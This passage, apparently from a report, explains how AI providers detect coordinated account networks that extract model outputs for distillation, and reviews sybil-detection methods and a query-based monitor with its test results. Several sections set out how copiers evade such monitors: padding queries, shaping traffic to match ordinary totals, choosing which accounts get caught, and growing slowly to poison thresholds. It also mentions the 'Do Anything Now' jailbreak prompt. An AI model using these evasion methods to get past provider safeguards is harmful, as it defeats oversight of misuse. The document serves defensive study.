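The attributes might include the payment card, the device, the address range (a block of neighbouring IP addresses), client settings, other request metadata and the hours when the account is active. The most useful ones are expensive to vary. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, argue that fake accounts tend to act together because machines and labour cost money, so an attacker runs many accounts from a few machines. Extraction campaigns face similar costs, since a new card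 or a home internet connection costs more than a new email address, which is almost free.

Rarity matters because half of a provider's customers may use the same programming library, while very few unconnected customers share a card. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a shared value points to a common operator:

LR = s / p

Here s is the chance that another account run by the same operator has the value, and p is the chance that an unrelated account has it. A provider can estimate s from past campaigns and p from customers it knows to be separate.

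In an invented example, a provider has a million accounts and one operator controls 100 of them. The provider has already identified one of the 100. The odds that the same operator runs another account chosen at random are about 1 to 10,000. The table shows invented likelihood ratios for five attributes that the two accounts might share.

| Shared attribute | Chance if same operator | Chance if unrelated | Likelihood ratio |
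|---|---|---|---|
| Official Python library | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| Client settings | 75% | 50% | 1.5 |
| Active hours | 75% | 25% | 3 |
| Large cloud company's address range | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Payment card | 20% | 0.002% | 10,000 |

If the attributes are independent, the provider can multiply their ratios. The four common attributes have a combined ratio of 2 × 1.5 × 3 × 4 = 36, which raises the odds to 36 in 10,000, a probability of about 0.4%. The card alone raises the odds to even, a probability of 50%. All five attributes together raise the odds to 36 to 1, a probability of about 97%.

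Different cards would be only weak evidence against a link between the accounts. The ratio for a mismatch is (1 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.00002), or about 0.8, because this operator has several cards and most pairs of its accounts don't share one.

Real attributes are rarely independent. The client settings may be the Python library's defaults, in which case the provider has counted one fact twice. This double counting makes little difference here, but ten redundant ratios of 1.5 would multiply to about 58, which is more than the combined ratio for the four common attributes.

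A large campaign can also distort estimates of rarity. If 20,000 of the million accounts belong to one network and all use the same odd setting, that setting appears on at least 2% of accounts and looks fairly ordinary. Measuring rarity among long-standing customers would reduce this problem.

As with prompts, comparing every pair would take too long, so the provider scores only pairs of accounts that share at least one uncommon value. A card used by 20 accounts produces 190 pairs. The provider scores each pair by adding the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, which gives the same ranking as multiplying the ratios and is easier to compute. It then links every pair that scores above a threshold and treats each connected group of accounts as a cluster.

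Linking can join accounts that have nothing in common. A freelance developer who works for two companies from one laptop might connect all of both companies' accounts. The reviewer therefore has to check which evidence holds a cluster together, and whether removing one account would split it. A link also shows only common control, not extraction. A company whose 500 employees share a card, a network and a software package would correctly get an extremely high link score.

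### Methods from social networks

Social networks had to find groups of fake accounts long before AI companies did, because sellers use such accounts to supply likes and followers. In *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012) introduced SybilRank, which ranks accounts by their connections to real people, on the assumption that fake accounts have few friendships with real users.

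Staff first verify some real accounts, and SybilRank divides a fixed amount of trust among them. In each round, every account splits its trust equally among its friends:

Tᵢ(v) = Σ Tᵢ₋₁(u) / deg(u)

Tᵢ(v) is the trust of account v after round i, the sum covers v's friends, and deg(u) is the number of friends u has. After enough rounds, an account's trust would depend only on how many friends it had. SybilRank stops well before then, when little trust has crossed the few friendships between real and fake users. It then divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts with the lowest results as the most suspicious.

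The researchers tested SybilRank on Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11 million users. Judging from samples, about 90% of the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, compared with about 5% of the accounts that users reported. They estimated that staff would need about 570 hours to find 180,000 fakes with SybilRank, compared with 10,300 hours using user reports. Further up the list, the share of fakes fell abruptly to about 50% and then 10%, because some fakes had befriended many real users. A later system, Íntegro, also predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes, and Boshmaf (2016) reports that it achieved up to ten times SybilRank's precision at Tuenti.

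SybilRank spreads trust along friendship links, which API customers don't have. A provider could instead spread suspicion from banned accounts to accounts that share their cards or addresses. But suspicion would then reach every innocent customer who used the same address range as a banned account, unless the provider gave common attributes very little weight. SybilRank's ranking of accounts carries over better, because it lets reviewers start with the most suspicious accounts without treating any score as proof.

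*CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) looked for groups of Facebook users who liked the same Pages at about the same time. A seller of likes with a limited number of accounts must reuse them for many clients, so the same accounts keep appearing together. The search starts from a random like and collects the users who liked that Page around the same time. It finds other Pages that those users liked at similar times, then adjusts the set of Pages and the time windows to capture more matching users. Facebook ran many of these searches in parallel.

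Each Page has its own time window, so a seller can't avoid detection by waiting between clients. As an illustration, Beutel and colleagues set the limits at 20 accounts, five Pages and one week. A seller with 1,000 accounts could use all of them on four Pages, but would have to stay below 20 likes a week on any other Page.

In February 2013, the researchers inspected 22 random CopyCatch clusters and found that all involved deceit. Only five involved fake accounts. Malicious browser extensions were responsible for 13, and other malware, stolen credentials and social engineering for the remaining four. In 17 of the 22 clusters, CopyCatch had therefore correctly linked accounts whose owners were victims, as a company would be if someone stole its API key.

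CopyCatch is difficult to apply to an API because every customer queries the same few models, so simultaneous use of a model is almost no evidence that accounts are coordinated. A seller of likes also has to send them to a particular client's Page, while a laboratory can collect an answer through any available account.

SynchroTrap, which Cao and colleagues built with Facebook, is closer to what an API provider needs because it can also compare the addresses that accounts connect from. Two actions match if they involve the same object, such as an IP address, and occur within a set time of each other, such as an hour. SynchroTrap uses J, the measure applied to shingles above, to calculate how similar two accounts are. If two accounts log in through the same address 40 and 50 times in a week, and 36 of those logins match, J is 36/(40 + 50 − 36), or 0.67. SynchroTrap links pairs of accounts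 whose J is above a threshold, treats each connected group as a cluster and discards clusters of fewer than 200 accounts.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram, involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's security staff checked random samples and confirmed that over 99% were malicious. The login results are the most relevant to an API. SynchroTrap found 564,000 accounts in 321 login campaigns, and Facebook's existing methods had caught only about 12,000 of those accounts. The random samples show high precision, but the detection rate is unknown because nobody could count the campaigns that SynchroTrap missed.

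SynchroTrap's minimum cluster size of 200 accounts would be a problem for an AI company. Zhipu's 273 accounts would have qualified only if SynchroTrap had linked about three-quarters of them in one cluster. Facebook also found a few addresses with more than 100,000 users a day, and sharing one of those is very weak evidence of coordination. If an operator gives every account its own residential proxy, SynchroTrap has no shared addresses to match.

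An operator could also run accounts from shared addresses but at staggered hours. Cao and colleagues prove an upper limit on how many accounts could avoid detection this way. With one-hour slots in a one-week window, the limit is the number of ways to choose 84 hours from 168, or about 2 × 10⁴⁹. The cost of obtaining accounts would stop an operator long before reaching that number.

Fake accounts can also hide by behaving partly like real ones, for example by following celebrities as well as paying clients. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, designed a method to resist this camouflage. Fraudar looks for a set S of followers and followed accounts with unusually many links between them, and scores it as:

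g(S) = f(S) / |S|

Here f(S) is the total weight of the links inside the set, and |S| is the number of accounts in it. Fraudar starts with all the accounts and repeatedly removes the one whose removal leaves the highest score. It then returns the highest-scoring set it found along the way. Hooi and colleagues prove that this set has at least half the highest possible score. Each link has a weight of 1/log(d + 5), where d is the followed account's number of followers, so following a celebrity adds little to the score. Camouflage adds links outside the set and leaves those inside unchanged, so it can't reduce the set's score.

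On a 2009 copy of Twitter's network with 41.7 million users, Fraudar found 4,031 accounts that followed 4,313 others, with 68% of all possible links between the two groups present. The researchers labelled a sample without knowing which accounts Fraudar had picked. They classed 57% of the sampled followers as fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of unflagged accounts with similar numbers of followers and 12% of random unflagged accounts. The other 43% of the sampled followers showed no such sign, so the result would not justify banning the whole group.

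A provider could use Fraudar by replacing the followed accounts with attribute values, such as cards and address ranges. Fraudar's weights would differ less from one another than weights based on likelihood ratios. In the invented example, a card used by 20 accounts would have 3.8 times the weight of a cloud range used by 200,000, compared with 6.6 times if the weights were the logarithms of the likelihood ratios.

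Fraudar's protection against camouflage would help less with API traffic than it does on Twitter. Accounts run by a follower seller have to follow the customer, but an extraction campaign's accounts don't have to share a payment card. Looking for dense groups in the queries themselves may not help. When Khilar ran Fraudar on chat data containing simulated campaigns, it caught them in at most 1% of weeks.

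Queries were much more useful when the provider had already linked part of a campaign. Starting from 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's own method recovered 96% to 100% of them. The test used ideal thresholds and assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size, so results in practice would probably be worse.

### Timing evidence

Timing can link accounts that share no payment card or address. An operator's software may take jobs from one queue and give each to the next free account. The accounts would then start together when a batch arrived and stop together when it ended. Anthropic may have seen this pattern in DeepSeek's synchronised traffic.

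Load balancing could also make accounts compensate for one another. If ten accounts together send 6,000 requests an hour and one reaches its limit, the other nine must each go from 600 requests an hour to about 667 to maintain the total. Unconnected customers may start work at the same time by chance, but they have no reason to send more requests when another customer stops.

To look for synchronised bursts, a provider can count each account's requests in five-minute slots and compare the counts after removing the general rise and fall in traffic. Otherwise, jobs scheduled on the hour and programs retrying after an outage would link thousands of unrelated accounts. Two unrelated accounts that are each active in 10% of the slots will also overlap by chance in about 1% of them, or about 20 of the 2,016 slots in a week.

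An operator can blur the bursts with random delays, which cause little disruption when nobody is waiting for the answers. Hiding the compensation is more disruptive, because some accounts would have to stay idle while there was work to do.

Bans also provide timing evidence. After closing a group of accounts, the provider can see which others become busier and whether they take up the same tasks. The second pool did both when Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool. The length of the delay suggests how the operator obtained the replacements. A switch within minutes would suggest that the other accounts were already set up. Khilar notes that the US agencies' advisory describes automated failover, in which software switches to another route when one closes.

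An operator that returns more slowly after a ban may have had to find new accounts. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave life scientists covert access to Claude. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks its developers were using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities.

Work that moves after a ban can also mislead. When a provider shuts down one proxy service, the service's customers may move to a competitor the same evening. The two services would then look like parts of one network, although they shared only their customers.

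### Attributing a network before acting

Anthropic calls the networks behind proxy services "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each one it bans. These networks spread their traffic over Anthropic's own API and third-party cloud platforms, so closing one route doesn't stop them. One service had more than 20,000 accounts. If a provider banned 200 of them a day while the operator opened 200 more, the network would stay the same size, and the operator would learn which accounts were easy to detect and could change the others.

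Anthropic says it tries to attribute suspicious activity to a particular organisation instead of banning proxy accounts individually. This gives investigators a reason to look for the organisation's other accounts, including those with unremarkable traffic, and to close them together. Keeping records of banned accounts lets a provider connect them to new cases. For example, Anthropic traced the logins of one reseller's account to proxies also used by an account farm the company had already banned.

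Delaying a ban lets the copier keep collecting answers during the investigation. At the peak rate of Alibaba's campaign, a ten-day delay would have allowed nearly 30 million more exchanges. Anthropic has not published a comparison of the two approaches, and even a mass ban can miss a large part of a network, as Alibaba's second pool shows. Anthropic does not always wait for a complete picture. When it is confident that a set of requests belongs to a distillation campaign, it blocks them and bans the associated accounts.

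### One network, many customers

One proxy service may carry requests from several laboratories and many ordinary users, so an accusation can be wrong even if every link in the account graph is correct.

Anthropic noticed the reseller's account that it traced through shared proxies because someone had used the account to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The account turned out to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them had written the application in about an hour, so blaming that customer for all the account's traffic would have been a serious mistake.

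The same mistake can be much larger in a distillation case. Suppose a proxy service sends each request through whichever of its 20,000 accounts is free. Laboratory A sends half the requests, laboratory B sends a tenth and ordinary users send the rest. Within weeks, nearly every account will have carried some of A's requests. The provider could truthfully report finding A's traffic on nearly all 20,000 accounts, but readers might conclude that A sent everything on those accounts, which is twice the true amount. The provider could say the same about B, and readers might then overestimate B's traffic tenfold.

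To avoid this, the provider has to attribute individual requests or sessions as well as accounts. A fixed prompt, a project name in code, or client metadata that the service failed to remove could help separate the customers. Requests without such evidence should stay unattributed, even if they came through the same account.

Sometimes the laboratory may own the proxy service. Anthropic says that MiniMax set one up through a shell company with no obvious connection to it. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax created it to collect exchanges for training. If so, MiniMax is responsible for the collection, and the customers may not know about it. The account graph could look just like an independent reseller's, so the provider would need other evidence, such as company records, to show who was behind the service.

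## Finding coordinated groups from their queries alone

If an operator gives every account its own payment card, device and home internet connection, the provider has only the queries to link the accounts. In a study published in October 2026, Khilar examined whether queries alone can expose a group of colluding accounts. The aim was a monitor that raises an alarm in at most 1% of weeks without a campaign and gives reviewers a short list of accounts with each alarm.

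### Ordinary users also move together

The main obstacle is that honest users can also look coordinated. Hundreds of students ask a chatbot about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts may send one template from several accounts. A monitor that looks for the most coordinated group will therefore find one every week, even if no campaign is running. Khilar concludes that queries can expose a campaign only when it looks more unusual than every honest group active that week.

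Suppose a provider has scored the most distinctive ordinary group in each of 100 past weeks. The score was 3 or less in 99 of those weeks and 5 in the other, an exam week. To keep false alarms to 1% of weeks, the provider has to set the threshold at 3. A campaign that scores 2.8 then goes undetected, even if it would have scored higher than every ordinary group in nearly all of those weeks.

Real chat logs contain plenty of such groups. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) found in *WildChat* that 531 users of a free chatbot had sent the same "Do Anything Now" prompt, which circulates online as a way around a model's safety rules. *WildVis* (2024), a paper on a tool for exploring chat logs, reports that the same data contain a distinct cluster of requests for prompts to give the image generator Midjourney. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) report in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign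 Activity with Network Analysis* that users reacting to real-world events also caused false positives on Twitter.

A single group of honest accounts with similar queries can hide a campaign. In a simulation with image queries, Khilar added clusters of ten honest accounts that sent half their queries on one narrow subject. These clusters scored 83 to 159 on a measure of concentration, while the campaigns scored 26 to 30. With one such cluster in each window, monitors that had previously caught every campaign missed almost all of them.

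### The test traffic

For more realistic tests, Khilar used English messages from WildChat, Zhao and colleagues' chatbot log. The chatbot didn't require an account and the public log replaces each IP address with a code, so Khilar treated each code as one account. This merges people who share an address and splits people whose address changes.

The development data covered 56 weeks up to April 2024, with the last 24 reserved for testing. Khilar kept adjusting the design after seeing results from those 24 weeks, so the results were probably too favourable. To correct for this, Khilar fixed the design and ran it once on data from 17 later weeks, May to the end of August 2024, which had not been used in any decision. Khilar also wrote down 184 predictions during the study and published the outcomes, including the 74 that failed.

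Each traffic window contained 64 to 364 accounts that had sent at least ten queries in the week. Khilar replaced 50 of them with colluding accounts that sent as many queries as typical users. The campaign sent about 1,640 queries a week, or 33 per account. That is about five a day, close to the average of six for Moonshot's relay accounts. The campaign's prompts came from public training datasets, such as the generated mathematics questions in MetaMathQA, or from real users. In the later weeks, a detection counted only if the monitor flagged the window with the campaign but not the same window without it.

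WildChat is not typical of chatbot use, let alone API use. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared it with conversations from about 12,000 Bing Copilot users and found that it over-represents heavy, proficient users. It also contains many templated prompts that look like API traffic, especially from September 2024, just after Khilar's test weeks end. An API provider would probably see more templates than Khilar did, and therefore more benign coordination.

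### From queries to a matrix

The monitor begins by summarising each account's queries as a topic fingerprint. It turns each query into an embedding and measures the embeddings against waves that run through the embedding space in random directions. Every query falls somewhere in a wave's cycle, and the monitor records that position as an arrow of length one, like the hand of a clock. It then adds the arrows for all the account's queries:

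ρ(ω) = Σ exp(−i ω·xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the embedding of query j, ω sets the wave's direction and wavelength, and each exponential is one arrow. Four queries about fractions would produce arrows pointing in almost the same direction, with a combined length of nearly 4. The arrows for four unrelated queries might point to 12, 3, 6 and 9 o'clock and cancel out. The fingerprint consists of the totals for 300 waves.

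The next step compares the fingerprint with traffic from the previous four weeks:

y = V^(−1/2) (ρ − nμ) / √n

Here, n is the number of queries the account sent, μ is the fingerprint of an average query from those four weeks, and V describes how much single queries vary. Suppose an account sends 36 queries and an average query contributes 0.1 on one wave, so ordinary queries would total about 3.6. If the account's total is 9.6, the excess is 6, and dividing by √36 gives 1. If single queries typically vary by 0.5 on that wave, dividing by 0.5 gives a deviation of 2, or twice the usual random variation. The four-week reference period moves forward each week, so gradual changes in what people ask have little effect.

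The monitor then builds a matrix with a row and a column for every account. To fill in the entry for a pair of accounts, it multiplies their deviations wave by wave and adds the products. The entry is large when both accounts deviate in the same way and close to zero when their deviations are unrelated. Each diagonal entry compares an account with itself, so it measures how far that account is from normal.

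The monitor calculates the top eigenvector of this matrix, a list of weights that captures the strongest pattern among the accounts. If 50 accounts ask unusually many mathematics questions, they should receive large weights. The monitor treats as suspicious the smallest group of accounts that together carry half the weight.

### Removing each account's own weight

The diagonal is a problem because one honest user with an extreme interest can produce the strongest pattern alone. In an invented example, each account has two numbers instead of hundreds, the first for excess mathematics and the second for excess chemistry. Two colluding accounts that ask only about mathematics each have a deviation of (4, 0), and an honest student who asks only about chemistry has a deviation of (0, 5).

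If the copier replaces half of each colluding account's queries with ordinary ones, the account's deviation shrinks to (2, 0), because ordinary queries add nothing to it on average. The table shows the strength of each pattern before and after this padding, first in the plain matrix and then in a hollowed one that ignores the size of deviations.

| | No padding | Half padding |
|---|---|---|
| Colluding accounts' deviations | (4, 0) and (4, 0) | (2, 0) and (2, 0) |
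| Plain matrix: colluding pair | 16 + 16 = 32 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Plain matrix: chemistry student | 25 | 25 |
| Hollowed matrix: colluding pair | 1 | 1 |
| Hollowed matrix: chemistry student | 0 | 0 |

In the plain matrix, padding makes the student look more suspicious than the colluding accounts. Padding does not affect the hollowed matrix in this example because both colluding accounts still point towards mathematics.

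To hollow the matrix, the monitor first subtracts the average deviation of all accounts that week, which removes any change that affects everyone. (The example leaves out this step.) It then calculates each entry as

R(a, b) = (yₐ · y_b) / (|yₐ| |y_b|)

and sets the diagonal to zero. R is the cosine of the angle between two deviations, so it is 1 when they point the same way, whatever their lengths. The averaging step is important. Without it, a hollowed monitor raised false alarms in 8.4% of benign windows in Khilar's tests.

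Padding still provides some protection, because a random sample of ordinary queries is never perfectly average. If the padded accounts had deviations of (2, 1) and (2, −1), R would be 0.6, and the pair would be easier to confuse with ordinary users who happen to share an interest.

### Scoring the group and setting the threshold

Once the monitor has chosen a group, it measures how concentrated the group's queries are at two scales. Long waves respond to a shared topic, while short waves respond mainly to near-duplicates. The score is

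T = log S(long) − log S(short)

where S is 1 for independent ordinary queries and larger for concentrated ones. If S is 20 at the long scale and 2 at the short one, T is log 10, or about 2.3. If hundreds of people paste the same prompt, S might be 20 at both scales, and T would be zero.

This score is useful because it is a ratio within one group, so changes in the population's size or interests largely cancel out, and a threshold set in one month still works in the next. Khilar designed it for a different reason, on the theory that generated datasets contain few duplicates while groups of ordinary users often repeat queries. The tests did not support that theory, since adding exact repeats to a campaign reduced detection only from 79% to 73% of weeks.

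The threshold is the 99th percentile of scores from past weeks, with each week compared with the month before it. Shuffling queries among accounts, a common shortcut for simulating ordinary traffic, removes the coordination that the threshold has to allow for. If 30 students ask about the same assignment, shuffling scatters their questions over hundreds of accounts, so the provider would set the threshold too low and get a false alarm at the next deadline. The provider also has to keep updating the threshold, because thresholds based on unshuffled weeks from early in the log produced false alarms in 12% of later weeks instead of 1%.

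The method takes little compute. Analyzing a week of traffic from a few hundred accounts took about a fifth of a second on one modest graphics processor.

### What the monitor caught during development

The table compares the plain version with other detectors on the 24 development weeks. Each detector's threshold was meant to flag 1% of benign windows. The generated mathematics and code prompts came from MetaMathQA and Magicoder, and the broad instructions came from Alpaca, which covers many kinds of task.

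| Detector | Benign windows flagged | Mathematics | Code | Broad instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain matrix and two-scale score | 0.7% | 93% | 62% | 1% |
| Concentration of the whole window | 4.1% | 71% | 46% | 0% |
| MMD | 11.6% | 60% | 32% | 1% |
| Fraudar | 2.9% | At most 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Each account separately | 5.3% | At most 1% | 0% | 0% |

Judging accounts separately was useless because each colluding account sent a normal number of queries and looked ordinary by itself. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test raised far more false alarms than it did in Liu and colleagues' evaluation, because its threshold went out of date as real traffic changed from week to week.

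No detector in the table caught the campaign of broad instructions in more than 1% of weeks. This is a serious weakness, because a laboratory that wants to copy general ability would send this kind of mixture. The mathematics campaign was easier to detect partly because WildChat's users seldom ask about mathematics, which made up about 6% of a sample that Zhao and colleagues classified. The same campaign might look ordinary on a tutoring service. The monitor responds to a coordinated shift in topic, not to extraction itself, so honest customers running benchmark tests can also trigger it.

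When the plain version raised an alarm, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign. It flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's 50 accounts, or about 6 to 15. A reviewer would get a few very good leads but would have to find most of the campaign by other means.

### Results on the later weeks

Khilar compared the plain matrix with two hollowed versions on the 17 later weeks. One hollowed version scores only the group behind the strongest pattern, while the other scores up to 20 groups and keeps the highest score. The campaign again used generated mathematics questions. In the padded version of the campaign, half of each account's queries came from real users.

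| Test | Monitor | Benign windows flagged | Mathematics | Half padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows of 64–252 accounts | Plain | 1.8% | 86% | 0% |
| | Hollowed, one group | 1.9% | 100% | 57% |
| | Hollowed, up to 20 groups | 1.9% | 97% | 0% |
| Same windows, second embedding model | Plain | 1.3% | 86% | 0% |
| | Hollowed, one group | 0.3% | 100% | 89% |
| | Hollowed, up to 20 groups | 0% | 100% | 0% |
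| Whole weeks, 260–469 accounts | Plain | 1.0% | 90% | 0% |
| | Hollowed, one group | 0.5% | 100% | 96% |
| | Hollowed, up to 20 groups | 2.5% | 100% | 0% |

Only the hollowed monitor with one group caught any padded campaigns. Its detection rate in the smaller windows varied between 50% and 57% when Khilar redrew the campaign's prompts, so the full range was 50% to 96%. This is a real improvement on the plain version, but the padding was fairly mild, making up only half of the queries. A proxy service could easily carry nine ordinary queries for every useful one, and Khilar did not test the hollowed monitor at that level.

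Examining more groups made padded campaigns harder to detect. The threshold has to allow for the highest-scoring of 20 ordinary groups each week, so it is higher, and the padded campaign no longer exceeded it. The same method had caught 36% to 42% of padded campaigns in the development weeks.

Ordinary users were also more coordinated in the later period. Khilar measured this by comparing the strongest pattern in the hollowed matrix with the strongest pattern after shuffling queries among accounts. A ratio of 1 would mean that ordinary accounts were no more coordinated than expected by chance. The ratio was 1.14 in the development weeks and 2.22 in the later ones. Because it nearly doubled within one public log, a provider should measure its own traffic regularly rather than rely on someone else's figure. Khilar released a program for doing so.

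The false positive rates are less precise than they look because Khilar drew many windows from each week, and windows from the same week resemble one another. The 17 weeks therefore provide only 17 independent tests. In the first test, all of each monitor's false alarms came from two or three of those weeks. Even if a monitor raised no false alarms in 24 weeks, its true rate could be as high as 12%. The second embedding model adds little reassurance because its developers built it from the first.

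False alarms also accumulate with repeated use. Over 16 weeks without a campaign, about a quarter of Khilar's runs produced at least one false alarm. An alternative is to keep a running total that starts at 1, rises after suspicious weeks and falls after ordinary ones, and to raise an alarm if it reaches 100. Without a campaign, the total behaves like the stake of a gambler making fair bets, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. With 320 past windows for comparison, one week could multiply the total by no more than about 9.4. Two weeks could raise it only to about 88, so flagging even an obvious campaign takes at least three. The plain monitor typically took three weeks to flag the mathematics campaign this way. Khilar did not try the method with the one-group hollowed monitor, the version a provider would most want to use.

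### Attacks on the monitor

A copier who knows how the monitor works can evade it more effectively than by padding the campaign with ordinary queries. Khilar arranged the mathematics prompts so that the campaign's running total stayed close to that of ordinary traffic. This reduced the plain monitor's detection rate from 80% to 31% without any padding.

The copier can also decide which accounts get caught. Khilar gave the most distinctive 30% of queries to five accounts and spread the rest over the other 45. The plain monitor still detected the campaign in 92% of weeks, but the group it flagged included none of the other 45 accounts. Banning the flagged accounts would have left 90% of the campaign's accounts active. The hollowed monitors flagged 49% to 59% of the other 45 accounts because they give an extreme account no more weight than a mild one.

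A slowly growing campaign is more dangerous because it becomes part of the history that the monitor uses to define normal traffic. Khilar steadily increased a campaign over the eight weeks before the test. The table compares detection in the later weeks for a campaign that began suddenly and one that grew slowly.

| Monitor | Sudden start | Slow growth |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, thresholds from all past weeks | 80% | 2% |
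| Plain, thresholds from the last eight weeks | 79% | 32% |
| Hollowed, one group | 98% | 32% |
| Hollowed, up to 20 groups | 89% | 0% |

The problem remains even with a longer history. At 40 windows a week, a full year contains 2,080 windows, and the 99th percentile depends on the 21 highest scores. One high-volume week of the campaign could produce all 21, which would put the threshold at roughly the campaign's own score.

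With heavy contamination, Liu and colleagues' detector flagged most benign windows, which a provider would soon notice. In Khilar's test, the thresholds rise as the campaign grows, so the provider sees fewer alarms and may take that as good news. A copier may cause this without planning to. OpenAI's July campaign grew over about four weeks, perhaps only because its operators needed time to obtain accounts.

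The obvious defence is to keep a copy of the reference traffic from before the campaign. On the development weeks, this raised the plain monitor's detection of a slowly growing campaign from 12% to 44%, but false alarms rose to 5.2% of benign windows because the old copy no longer matched what people were asking. Khilar recommends keeping both old and current versions and checking how the thresholds change. A provider could use a rising threshold to decide where to look for a campaign, but not as proof of one, since a new fashion among users could also cause the rise. An automatic test based on the difference between the two versions caught only 3% of slowly growing campaigns.

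### Small campaigns in large populations

In all these tests, the colluding accounts made up 14% to 50% of the window. A real provider may have 100,000 or more active accounts, and 50 colluding accounts would be at most 0.05% of them. Even the 3,500 accounts that Alibaba's operators used on their busiest day would be 0.35% of a million.

At shares of 2.5% or below, every monitor Khilar tried either missed most campaigns or raised too many false alarms. To find out why, Khilar built larger populations by combining accounts from different weeks of the year, and set each threshold using the benign test windows themselves. A provider can't set thresholds that way, so the results in the table are better than it could expect.

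| Accounts | Colluding share | Plain | Hollowed, one group | Hollowed, up to 20 groups | Up to 20 groups, half padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 0% | 100% | 83% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 0% | 93% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 3% | 100% | 17% |

The campaign still stood out from random noise as the population grew, but the plain monitor selected the wrong group. When Khilar used the monitor's score on the true list of colluding accounts, that group exceeded the threshold at every population size. In the hollowed matrix, the colluding accounts formed the strongest pattern among 1,000 accounts, the second strongest among 2,500 and the fourth strongest among 10,000. The stronger patterns came from coordinated groups of honest users. With padding, the campaign fell to ninth at the largest population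 size.

Looking at 20 groups solves much of this problem in principle, but Khilar could not set a reliable threshold in advance. With 5,000 to 7,552 accounts, the best attempt caught 53% to 100% of unpadded campaigns and 3% to 10% of padded ones, with false alarms in 5% of windows. Real populations are probably harder still, because the test combined accounts from different weeks, which breaks up groups that formed around the same deadline or news story.

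Dividing the population at random into smaller windows does not help. A provider that split 1,000 accounts into 50 windows would put about one colluding account in each, with no partner to compare it with. Khilar ran 352 tests with one colluding account per window, and every detector failed. A selective division might work better. If a provider looked only at accounts less than a month old with signs of a residential proxy, a campaign might make up several percent of them instead of a fraction of one percent. Khilar did not test this, and a patient operator could use older accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for cyberattacks whose advantage over checking conversations separately also narrowed as benign traffic grew.

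### Starting from a few linked accounts

If metadata exposes part of a campaign, the provider doesn't have to guess which query pattern to look for. Suppose a shared payment card links 15 of 50 colluding accounts. Their average deviation gives a direction, such as towards mathematics and slightly away from everything else. The provider can then rank all other accounts by how closely they follow that direction. An honest group with a stronger pattern doesn't interfere, because its queries deviate in a different direction.

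This explains how Khilar could recover nearly all of a campaign's accounts from 30% of them, even in populations of 2,500 to 10,000, where the monitors did poorly on their own. The method added the 50 accounts most similar to the known ones. If none of those 50 were already known, at least 15 must have been innocent, since only 35 colluding accounts were left to find. The provider would still need to review the list before banning anyone.

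Grouping accounts by their queries also makes account attributes more useful as evidence. In the earlier account graph example, the four common attributes, such as active hours, raised the probability of a link to only about 0.4% for a random account. If the query monitor has produced a group in which half the accounts belong to the operator, the starting probability is 50%, and the same attributes raise it to 97%. This calculation assumes that the attributes are independent of the queries. They may not be, because a class of students could easily share both a subject and working hours.

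### Randomised throttling

All these monitors depend on past traffic, which changes and may contain a campaign. Khilar proposes a test that relies instead on the provider's own random choices. The provider throttles a suspicious group (limits how much its accounts can use the model) during randomly chosen periods and checks whether other accounts do more of the same work during those periods.

Suppose that over four weeks, the provider happens to throttle the group in the first and third. Similar accounts outside the group send 90, 50, 88 and 52 mathematics queries in the four weeks. They average 89 when the group is throttled and 51 when it isn't, a difference of 38. There are 14 possible schedules with at least one throttled week and one normal week, and none of the other 13 would have produced such a large difference. The probability of a difference this large by chance is therefore 1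 in 14, or about 7%.

That would be weak evidence, so Khilar used 12 weeks, which allow 4,094 schedules. The calculation stays valid however much ordinary traffic changes, because those changes can't depend on the provider's random schedule. In 120 simulated runs with no connection between the groups, the test raised one false alarm at the 1% level, about as expected.

The test detected the campaign in every run when the throttled group contained about half the colluding accounts and the campaign moved their work to the others. A campaign could avoid detection by dropping that work instead, but it lost 40% of its output. The test could not work if the group contained every colluding account, because no others were left to take over the work.

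The test can also flag honest teams. A company may share one queue of jobs among 20 accounts and send each job to whichever account is available. When Khilar throttled half the accounts in such a team, the test wrongly identified the team as a campaign in 82% to 98% of runs. A positive result therefore shows that accounts share work, which an account graph might also have revealed, but not why they share it.

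Even when the test finds a real campaign, it slows down legitimate customers too. In populations of 5,000 to 7,552 accounts, 54% to 73% of the accounts that the monitor selected belonged to the campaign. Khilar estimates that the provider would throttle 16 to 42 legitimate accounts for each detection. The test is also slow. Its twelve weekly periods take almost three months, while Zhipu's extraction run in June lasted ten days. Daily periods would be faster, but honest use rises and falls with the working week, and Khilar did not test whether a campaign's response would still stand out from that variation.

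## Campaigns built from natural or relayed queries

Khilar's monitors worked best on campaigns that sent far more mathematics questions than ordinary users do. When the simulated campaign sent prompts drawn at random from real users, the monitors detected it in at most 4% of weeks. A laboratory can get real prompts from public chat logs, its own customers, or a company that resells access to a model.

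### Natural queries

The problem is older than chatbots. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) copied five image classifiers by sending each one 100,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. The copies reached 75% to 97% of the originals' accuracy.

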